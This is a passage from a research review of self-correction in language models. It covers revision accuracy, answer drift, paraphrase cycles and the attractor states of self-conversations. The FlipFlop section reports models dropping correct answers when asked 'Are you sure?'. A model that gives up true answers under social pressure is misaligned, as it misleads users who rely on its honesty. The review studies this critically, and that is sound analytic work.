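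The mathematics result is better evidence of repair, since the model couldn't guess a numerical answer from a short list of options. GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Because the answer key kept right answers from being changed, Reitich infers that the model repaired exactly four of its nine errors. But four new attempts that happened to succeed would produce the same scores.

Without the answer key, accuracy fell for both models on both tests. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA means it abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round of revision.

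The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy the models lost when revising. Llama 2 lost 18.5 points on GSM8K in the first round when Huang and colleagues asked it to report serious problems with its answer, but only 4 points when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. The same change reduced GPT-4-Turbo's loss from 3.5 points to 0.5. None of the three prompts they tried on these two models raised accuracy on either test.

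Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains came from a poor first prompt. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text that included every concept on a list. With Self-Refine's own prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a more informative prompt for the first attempt, that attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain had come from instructions that the model received only in the review step.

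In a survey of the literature, Kamoi and colleagues similarly found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and on a few tasks exceptionally suited to it. They also criticized many studies for vague research questions. It is much easier to improve a careless first answer than the best answer the model could have given, and only improving the best answer is a reason to use reflection instead of a better prompt.

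### Right answers that give way to a challenge

Models often abandon correct answers when prompted to reconsider them, which suggests that reflection doesn't only deepen the basin around a first answer. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models completed seven classification tasks and then faced a challenge such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and all ten became less accurate, with an average drop of 17%.

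Asking "are you sure?" gives the model no information about the question. But people usually ask it when they have doubts, so a model trained on human conversation may well treat it as a hint that its answer is wrong. In terms of the earlier worked example, the challenge pushes the model away from its current answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When most first answers are right, this introduces more errors than it corrects.

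FlipFlop therefore measures how models respond to social pressure as well as how they reflect. Its results still show that models don't always stick to an answer they have given, since many right answers have basins shallow enough for a three-word question to dislodge them.

### The same revision task for people and models

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish real revision from re-generation by giving people the same task and collecting fresh answers from each model for comparison.

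In the Human–LLM Reflection Framework, a person or model first answers given only the task. They then see the task again with an earlier answer, which can be their own, another person's or another model's, and either keep or revise it.

The experiment used three tasks:

- **Film ratings:** read a review and estimate its score from 1 to 10 (908 reviews).
- **Mathematics:** given a question and an answer to it, which may be wrong, choose which of four explanations best matches that answer (709 questions).
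- **Order of events:** answer open-ended questions about when things happened (250 questions).

Between 10 and 15 non-expert annotators in India worked on each task, and four or five answered most items. The table compares their average performance with that of five models. The film ratings column shows mean squared error, where lower is better, and the other columns show accuracy.

| | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics | Order of events |
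|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, but no model did, and every model got worse at rating films. Newer models followed the same pattern on the mathematics task, where GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Tao and colleagues also found that people revised less often than the models, but far more of their revisions helped.

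The most informative comparison is with fresh answers, for which each model answered every question again without seeing its first answer. Tao and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times. On the mathematics task, revised and fresh answers were about equally accurate for four of the five models, but Claude did about two points worse when it revised. On the event-ordering task, the only significant difference was a 1.8-point gain for Claude from revising, which Tao and colleagues overlook in the text when they report no significant gains. On film ratings, all five models did worse by revising than by starting again.

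The mathematics results fit re-generation and the film ratings fit drift. But equal average accuracy is weaker evidence for re-generation than it appears, because a model that kept every first answer would also, on average, match a model that answered afresh. These models did revise fairly often, with helpful and harmful changes at comparable rates, but showing that they answered afresh would require comparing the two distributions question by question.

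Tao and colleagues explain the failure with the previous section's argument that revision alone adds no information. Their human results count against this explanation. The annotators had no external signal either when they revised their own work, and the paper reports that people gained while models did not under the same conditions. Since a reasoner with limited computation can gain from a second look, the more interesting question is why the models didn't. (The human gains have their own uncertainty, because the tests against fresh answers cover only the models. Practice or extra time might have helped people just as much as seeing their earlier answers.)

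### One bit of help

To revise successfully, a model must identify which of its answers are wrong and replace them with better ones. To measure the first ability, Tao and colleagues compared how often each model revised wrong and right answers. On the mathematics task, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

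The paper presents the mathematics figure as clear evidence that models detect their errors, but answering again from scratch would produce a similar figure. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of picking the correct option on every question, and its errors are split equally among the other three. If it answers again without regard to its first answer, it will change 20% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 4.7. At 95% accuracy, the ratio is about 20. The five models' accuracy on this task ranged from 75% to 95%, so ratios of 3 to 21 are about what this rough calculation gives without any error detection. Some questions are harder than others for real models, which changes the exact numbers, but a ratio is evidence of detection only if it is higher than answering from scratch would produce.

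In the second experiment, the models did not have to detect their own errors. The researchers told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong and asked it to reconsider, without giving it the correct answer. A model that dropped its rejected answer and guessed at random among the other three options would correct 33.3% of its errors on average.

| Model | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|
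| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

All five models were more accurate with this signal than with plain self-reflection, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the benefit came from preserving right answers, of which the models kept 97% to 99.9%. Llama and Mistral gained more from keeping right answers than from fixing wrong ones.

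A model might do worse than guessing because it repeats an answer after learning that it's wrong, which would be a striking sign of a deep attractor. It might also switch to a different wrong option, which wouldn't mean that it was stuck. The questions a model gets wrong tend to have tempting wrong options, so its second choice may be worse than a random one. Tao and colleagues conclude that the signal often fails to overcome "a confident wrong prior", but the recovery rate doesn't show which of these happened.

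### Drift towards the typical answer

Tao and colleagues also studied where revised answers move. For each mathematics question, they had a model write several explanations without seeing its first one, converted them to vectors, and used the average to represent the model's typical response. They then measured how far the first and revised explanations were from that average using cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction.

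Revision brought all five models closer to their typical response, by an average of 0.113 for GPT-4o and up to 0.178 for DeepSeek-R1. Human explanations moved slightly away from the typical human response, by 0.086. In attractor terms, the models moved towards a default that exists independently of their first answer, rather than becoming more entrenched in that answer.

This finding is only indirectly linked to the worse film ratings, because the distances come from the mathematics task, where accuracy barely changed. The paper acknowledges that anchoring on the earlier text or a reduction in variance could also explain the worse ratings. Because the vectors represent the explanations, a change in wording would change them even if the model chose the same option.

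Revisions of other people's and other models' answers offer more support. On film ratings, the models mostly made each other's answers worse but improved the human ones. Human first ratings had larger errors than the models' ratings, so moving them towards a model's default helped, regardless of what was wrong with any particular rating. On the mathematics task, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, was broadly effective at revising answers. Human revisers, by contrast, rarely made anyone's answers worse overall, even those of models that outperformed them.

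A model doesn't always stick to its own default. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 and Mistral read each other's solutions to 500 problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, as it changed 114 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 32. Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, with 263 answers corrected and only 10 made wrong. Reading the other model's solutions moved each model's accuracy towards the other's, whether that was higher or lower. Reitich asked the models to solve each problem again, whereas Tao and colleagues asked for a judgement on the earlier answer, which may explain why their results differ.

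The second-pass prompt that Tao and colleagues used may itself have encouraged changes, because it told the model to "either agree or disagree" with the earlier answer and added that agreement wasn't required. As a control, they repeated the film-rating task with a neutral prompt that asked for a revision only if the model identified a specific error. The models then revised far less often and lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. So the original prompt caused part of the accuracy loss, and the revision rates in the main experiment apply only to that prompt.

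The prompt also attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", and the paper lists no separate wording for self-revision. The models still changed other sources' answers more often than their own. If the wording was the same in both cases, they favoured answers similar to those they would have generated anyway, even without being told which answers were theirs.

### How rarely a model must spoil a right answer

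The previous section's break-even rule implies that an accurate model can spoil very few correct answers before revision lowers its accuracy. Liu and Meng tested this on seven models in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), using GSM8K, MATH (harder competition problems), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several steps of inference). *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the same study under another title, defines the error introduction rate (1 − R) and the error correction rate (C) separately for each round.

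Only the models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini stayed level. Liu and Meng report that GPT-5 "and four others" became less accurate, although adding those five to the first three makes eight models instead of seven. GPT-5 lost accuracy while o3-mini gained it, so a more capable model isn't always better at revising its own work.

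The 0.5% figure describes these models on these datasets and isn't a general law. At 90% accuracy, a model that spoils 0.5% of its right answers loses 0.45 points in a round, which it can offset by fixing 4.5% of its wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, fixing 1.2% is enough. If the boundary really is so close to zero, the models that lost accuracy must have been fixing almost none of their wrong answers.

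Liu and Meng then tried to lower the error introduction rate directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini a "verify-first" prompt, which told it to check its answer before refining it. Its error introduction rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Losing 2% of right answers can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so at a constant rate the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The prompt made a negligible difference to models that were already below the 0.5% boundary, as their theory predicts.

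The decline stopped when the researchers changed the prompt, which is good evidence that it was caused by right answers being changed to wrong ones. It is not evidence that the model learned to correct itself. Since no right answers were lost, the errors that revision fixed account for its entire net effect, a gain of 0.2 points. The prompt apparently made both right and wrong answers more stable. Liu and Meng similarly argue that a prompt can prevent harm but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which they suspect depends on training.

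They also tested adaptive self-consistency, another way to stop harmful revision. It worked, but eliciting the model's confidence cost 3.8 percentage points.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A low correction rate could mean the model doesn't notice its errors, can't find the faulty step, or can't produce anything better. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these three abilities separately. DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its wrong solutions and asked it, in separate prompts, to judge whether the solution was correct, to fix it without help, and to fix it with a hint about where the error was.

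| Model | Errors | Detected | Fixed unaided | Fixed with hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude identified only 15 of its errors but fixed 43, so at least 28 of the fixes were to solutions it had not marked as wrong when asked. GPT-3.5 identified 137 errors and fixed 45. Identifying an error is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for fixing it, as one would expect if "fixing" often means solving the problem again.

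The three-round figures support the same conclusion. If each round were an independent attempt at the single-round success rate, three rounds would fix about 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's, close to the actual 68% and 61%. The same calculation gives 42% for DeepSeek, which fixed only 20%.

Li's main claim is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest model fixes the smallest share of its errors. Li explains this with the error depth hypothesis, which proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make arithmetic slips that are easy to fix.

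The evidence for the paradox is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, of which it fixed five. If it had fixed three more, its rate would have matched GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which covers almost all of the range for the other two models.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker. The models classified their own errors, and a model that recognises only 10% of its errors may not classify them reliably. The reported shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 errors, but they match four, three and two out of nine. Claude also doesn't fit the pattern. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 63% of its errors, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude fixed slightly more of its errors.

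Even if the paradox is real, it may only reflect which errors each model makes. A strong model has already solved the easier problems, so its remaining errors are on harder ones. A larger share of its errors will also come from any questions with ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key, which reflection can't fix. The same selection effect makes C fall over rounds when some errors are permanent. A fair comparison would use only problems that all three models got wrong, or have all three correct the same faulty solutions. Until someone does that, we can't conclude from this result that more capable models are worse at correcting a given error or that their wrong answers have deeper basins.

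The effect of hints is also less clear than Li suggests. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek improved, from five fixes to eight. The hints came from each model's own attempt to locate its error, so GPT-3.5 and Claude may have fixed fewer errors because their hints pointed to the wrong step. Li tested revision only on wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

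More recent models still often fail to pick out the correct solutions among their own attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (ICML 2026) tested models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. The paper calculates this as 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt solves about 35% of the problems. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

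So these models have some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which gives GPT-5.4-mini a gain of about seven points. But choosing among eight candidates is easier than revising, because the right answer is already among them and the model doesn't have to produce it.

### Multiple choice and free text

How well self-correction works may depend as much on the form of the answer as on the model. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same questions. The questions came from two datasets, one about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to and one that invites common misconceptions. Six models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each question and then reviewed their answers up to five times.

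In the multiple-choice version, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept their right answers but seldom corrected wrong ones. In the free-text version, they changed their answers far more often. Many of the early changes were improvements, but harmful changes became more common later. Rahmani and colleagues call the multiple-choice pattern "logit inertia" and the free-text pattern semantic drift. A logit is the score a model gives an option before converting scores to probabilities.

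A model that strongly favours one option can repeat its answer even when it answers afresh, so inertia alone doesn't establish an attractor. Rahmani and colleagues didn't compare the revisions with fresh answers, so we can't tell from the number of changes whether the first answer itself made the model more likely to repeat it.

The scoring could also explain part of the contrast between the formats. Checking a multiple-choice answer only requires matching an option, but Rahmani and colleagues used another language model to judge the free-text answers. If a model rephrased the same answer, it might get a different score, which would count as a change.

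Multiple choice does not always produce inertia, either. GPT-3.5 abandoned half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA, which is multiple choice. The classification tasks in the FlipFlop experiment also offered a fixed set of labels, and models changed nearly half of their answers. The most likely explanation is the prompt. Huang and colleagues asked the model to look for problems and FlipFlop questioned its answer, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked it to "review your previous responses" and answer again. An answer that is stable under a mild prompt can be unstable under a critical one, so any claim about an answer's stability has to specify the prompt.

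### Making the same kind of mistake again

All the experiments described so far treat an answer as right or wrong, or measure its distance from a correct score. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) uses a task with many valid answers, so researchers can check whether a model that fails twice makes the same kind of mistake both times.

Eight models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In one version of the task, the models invented four puzzles. In the other, they had to find four existing trick questions that weren't already in the test. Three language models judged every puzzle and rejected it if any of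 them found a fault.

For each rejected puzzle, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with that advice. The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. However, only rejected puzzles got another attempt, so the share couldn't fall. If every second attempt had the same 23% chance of success as the first, the share would have reached about 41%. By the same calculation, models that invented puzzles finished slightly below the expected share (28% against 31%), while those that searched for existing puzzles finished above it (60% against 49%).

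Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, worked somewhat better on average, but the difference wasn't clear for most individual models. Reasoning models improved about as much as the others, with both groups gaining about 22 percentage points on the paper's per-model averages.

When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same category as the first 85.4% of the time. A few categories accounted for most failures, however, and Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that failures drawn at random from the observed mix would match 74.7% of the time. The evidence that the model was stuck in a basin is therefore the difference of about 11 points, which is statistically solid but much smaller than the 85.4% figure suggests.

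In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, when it is actually one of the test's original items. After the judges rejected the riddle, the model submitted it again with the same justification. The model had understood and applied the rule against copying, but its false belief about the riddle determined both its answer and its check of that answer. This is the shared-misconception problem from the previous section, and here it persisted despite external feedback.

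### Which outcomes two answers can distinguish

A before-and-after experiment can detect a net gain or loss, but telling whether the change is correction or drift requires the comparison with fresh answers described earlier. The film ratings show drift by that test.

The closest tests of re-generation are Tao and colleagues' comparison of average accuracy and the plain retries in the puzzle experiment. Both suggest that much of what is called reflection is just a second attempt.

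Before-and-after experiments cannot detect entrenchment. That would take at least three measurements, to see whether the model becomes less likely to recover from an error as it keeps reasoning about the same question.

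## Experiments with many rounds of revision

Long chains of revision let researchers measure the output after every round, rather than only before and after a single revision. Researchers have had models rework their own output for 10 to 50 rounds, usually in tasks such as polishing an abstract, paraphrasing a sentence or holding a debate. Most of these tasks have no right answer, so the experiments can show whether the output settles but not whether it settles on an error.

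Edits that get smaller with each round show that the text is settling, but not that it is settling into an attractor. A spelling checker makes many changes to an essay the first time and none the second. If someone then swaps one correctly spelled word for another, the checker keeps the new word. Every correctly spelled essay is therefore a resting point for the checker, but not an attractor, because the checker doesn't undo the swap. Good evidence for an attractor has to show that different starting points lead to the same place, or that a run returns to where it was after a disturbance.

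### Edits that shrink

In the experiment behind *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. In each round it saw only the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract. The size of an edit is

Δₜ = (edit distance between versions t and t + 1) / (length of the longer version)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "cat" to "cart" takes one insertion, so Δ = 1/4. At the model's default temperature, the average edit closely followed the curve

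Δₜ ≈ A·exp(−kt) + c

with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070. On this curve, the first three rounds change 6.6%, 3.0% and 1.6% of the text. The part above c shrinks by about 60% each round, and the edits level off near 0.7%.

The paper calls this pattern textual relaxation. But a smooth decline in the average edit doesn't show that individual abstracts settle gradually. If 60% of the abstracts that were still changing suddenly stopped after each round, the average edit would shrink at the same rate.

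In the paper, an abstract counts as approximately converged once two consecutive rounds each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. All 50 abstracts met that standard at both temperature settings.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rounds to approximate convergence | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
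| Mean rounds until that first happened | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Average edit in the tenth round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

GPT-5.5 sometimes resumed editing an abstract after returning it unchanged. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, but only 28 did in the last round, so the model had resumed editing the other 19. It also did this with four abstracts at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. A deterministic model that returned a text unchanged once would do so in every later round, so even those runs contained some randomness.

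The prompt also encouraged GPT-5.5 to stop editing by instructing it to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing.

To check that the later versions were better and not just stable, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the original, the first revision and the final version of ten abstracts. It chose the final version every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0 out of 5, and it gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. The researchers acknowledge that a language-model judge may be biased.

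The convergence here was in style. The task had no right answer to recover, and the prompt told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, so a reviser that followed the prompt perfectly would have kept any false claim in an abstract.

The experiment also doesn't establish an attractor, because each abstract started from a single draft and ended at its own final text. Starting from several different drafts of the same abstract would show whether GPT-5.5 revises them toward the same text or only tidies each one, as the spelling checker does. One result weakly hints at a preferred style. At temperature 0, the first round changed 7.6% of the text in 15 abstracts from 2020, compared with 5.9% in the 2025 abstracts. This may be because recent authors write more like the model, or use a language model to edit their work.

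### The Mirror Loop

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) included tasks that do have right answers. Three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) worked through 144 sequences of ten rounds, divided equally among arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half the sequences, the models only criticised and revised their own output. The other half also included one grounding step in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual check.

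Without grounding, the average edit fell from 19.3% of the text in rounds 1 and 2 to 8.7% in rounds 6 and 7, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini, which was still changing about a sixth of its text in the later rounds. DeVilling describes the loop as approaching a fixed point, but only nine of GPT-4o-mini's 24 ungrounded sequences ever averaged edits below 5% over three consecutive rounds.

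The instructions may explain part of the decline. In every ungrounded round, the models had to improve or correct their answer "without adding new information", so the experiment is a poor test of whether a model would find something new to say if allowed to.

DeVilling reports that accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly, and that wrong answers persisted while the edits shrank. The claim about wrong answers is the most relevant in the paper, because those answers would be false fixed points. But the paper gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say how many wrong answers persisted. Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers keep changing, as the two-state model showed.

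The grounding step increased the average edit from 14.8% in round 2 to 19.0% in round 4, a relative increase of 28%. DeVilling takes this as evidence that contact with the outside world restores progress. The result shows that new input can enlarge edits that had been shrinking, but edit distance doesn't measure whether the changes make an answer more accurate. A new piece of text in the prompt is likely to change the response whether or not it is useful. To separate the effect of useful information from the effect of any new text, an experimenter could insert an irrelevant fact in some sequences and a real check in others, then compare how many wrong answers the models correct.

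### Paraphrases that alternate

When the instructions require a change in every round, the text can't settle on one version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions, although the researchers had expected the wording to keep varying because there are a huge number of ways to say the same thing. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's seventh paraphrase began "In this way", the eighth "In this manner" and the ninth "In this way" again.

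To measure the pattern, they compared each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the same normalised edit distance as in the abstracts experiment. τ is 1 if the text repeats exactly every two rounds. On English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high τ alone doesn't demonstrate a cycle. A grid of distances between every pair of rounds is better evidence, because it shows that even-numbered paraphrases resemble each other more than they resemble odd-numbered ones.

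According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle arises because models tend to reinforce certain forms of wording and because paraphrasing is invertible, meaning the original text is always a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. The cycle has two steps because an unchanged text isn't a paraphrase, so a one-step loop is impossible. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, the model fell into a three-step cycle, again returning to old wording as soon as the instructions allowed it.

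The cycle survived several attempts to break it:

- **More randomness:** raising the temperature made the paraphrases differ more, but they still alternated. Raising it further produced nonsense.
- **Different models:** the pattern remained when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns.
- **Different prompts:** choosing one of four prompts at random each round did not remove it. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. At that level, texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

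The result with alternating models is the most surprising, because it suggests that the preferred wordings are not specific to one model. But the main experiment's procedure also favoured predictable text, because in each round the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Wang and colleagues also altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. They conclude that small changes to the vocabulary can't overcome the cycle's strong pull.

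However, this isn't a clean test of return after a disturbance. Texts two rounds apart have two rounds of alterations between them. If the model undid none of these, they would add very roughly 0.10 to the distance and lower τ by the same amount. Only the synonym result shows a clearly smaller drop in τ, so the model may have reversed some of the replacements. A direct test would disturb the text once, let the loop continue, and check whether it rejoins the undisturbed run.

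The same pattern appeared when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it or made it more formal, with τ between 0.65 and 0.86. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but that task alternates between two languages by design. Polishing is the closest of these tasks to self-refinement. It produced a cycle, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped changing its abstracts, probably because it had explicit permission to leave good sentences alone.

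These results all concern wording. When a model alternates between two phrasings of a sentence, the claim stays the same, so both versions are true if the original was. The experiment also used only one starting version of each text, so it can't be used to measure how wide the basins are.

### Prompts that make a loop settle or wander

The comparison between polishing and GPT-5.5's revisions involves different models and different prompts. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) varied only the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and transformed it 50 times. One prompt asked for a slightly more natural version with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

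Tacheny scored the similarity in meaning between texts on a scale calibrated against human judgements. With the rewriting prompt, consecutive versions scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. With the negation prompt, consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory.

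The difference is large, but a model that follows instructions would be expected to show one, because one prompt was to preserve the meaning and the other was to reverse it. Still, the result fits the contrast between mild and critical review prompts in the previous section.

The evidence for an attractor is much weaker. Tacheny defines one as the centre of a run of consecutive texts that stay close together. This definition doesn't require testing a second starting point or showing that the texts return after a disturbance. The number of attractors also depends on how close the texts have to be. The rewriting loop has five clusters under the strictest of three thresholds, two under the middle one and one under the loosest.

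The same method could miss an attractor in the negation loop. A text joins a cluster only if its similarity to the text just before it is at least 0.8. If the loop alternated between a statement and its opposite, each text would be unlike the previous one, so the method would find no cluster even though the loop had settled into a two-step cycle. Tacheny reports no cycles, but the absence of clusters doesn't rule them out. The experiment used one model and one sentence, with a single reported run for each prompt, so it shows that the prompt matters but provides little evidence about the shape of any basin.

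### Conversations with characteristic endings

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* comes closer to testing many starting points. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The researchers converted every response to a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model talks more than the topic. All models began each topic from the same neutral opening, but their responses moved apart over the debate, and each model tended to finish in its own region of the vector space.

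To measure how distinct those regions are, the paper defines a basin separation score. For a model A, it is

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final responses from their own centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final responses and those of B, the other model for which this distance is smallest. The paper reports scores from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and treats any score above 1 as separation.

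That interpretation is wrong, because the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points always equals

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between their centres)²

so dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something that can't be negative. Two models with identical sets of final responses would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which happens only when a model's responses are more spread out than those of its neighbour. The score therefore doesn't establish separate basins by itself.

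The controls are more convincing. When the researchers gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant", the conversations still separated by model, so the regions aren't just a product of arguing for and against. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the conversations again reached similar regions. Across topics, roles and seeds, conversations from the same model tend to end up alike. This is stronger evidence of an attractor than shrinking edits are, although nobody disturbed a conversation and then left it alone to see whether it returned to the same region.

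Debates between different models instead disturb each model continually. The researchers measured how far each model's final response moved towards its partner's usual position, on a scale where 0 is where the model ended when debating its own copy and 1 is where its partner ended when debating its own copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, at 0.67. Haiku also made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. A partner would act like the constant push h in the earlier worked example, and these models differ in how much that push moves them.

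After every turn of the debates, each model filled in a questionnaire about its position. In the neutral conversations, the models settled at different levels of support, but they didn't simply move to more extreme versions of their initial positions. This counts against entrenchment as a general rule, since twenty turns with a copy of itself might seem an ideal setting for a model to talk itself into a stronger view. The topics were matters of opinion, though, and a model may respond differently to a factual answer it has already defended.

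The best-known example of a characteristic ending is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", for 200 conversations of 30 turns. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and then to mutual gratitude. Most ended in themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

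Claude also reached this state from very different starting points, entering it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role. This is fairly good evidence of a wide basin, though most of the tests didn't end there in that time. The length of the conversation also mattered. When the models could end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns and typically didn't reach the spiritual stage.

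Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compared how self-conversations ended across several generations of models, using 200 conversations per model. The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often declined into exchanges of single emoji (66% and 57%, respectively). Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation. How a self-conversation ends therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

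## Reasoning transcripts after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, keep thinking, and restate or change it several times before they finish, without being asked to. Many of their transcripts come from mathematics problems, which have right answers, so readers can check whether a model settles on an error.

### Confirming and correcting reflections

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500, which the best models almost always solve, and the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. A language model read each transcript and recorded every line that gave an answer or a result one trivial step from an answer. Human checkers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

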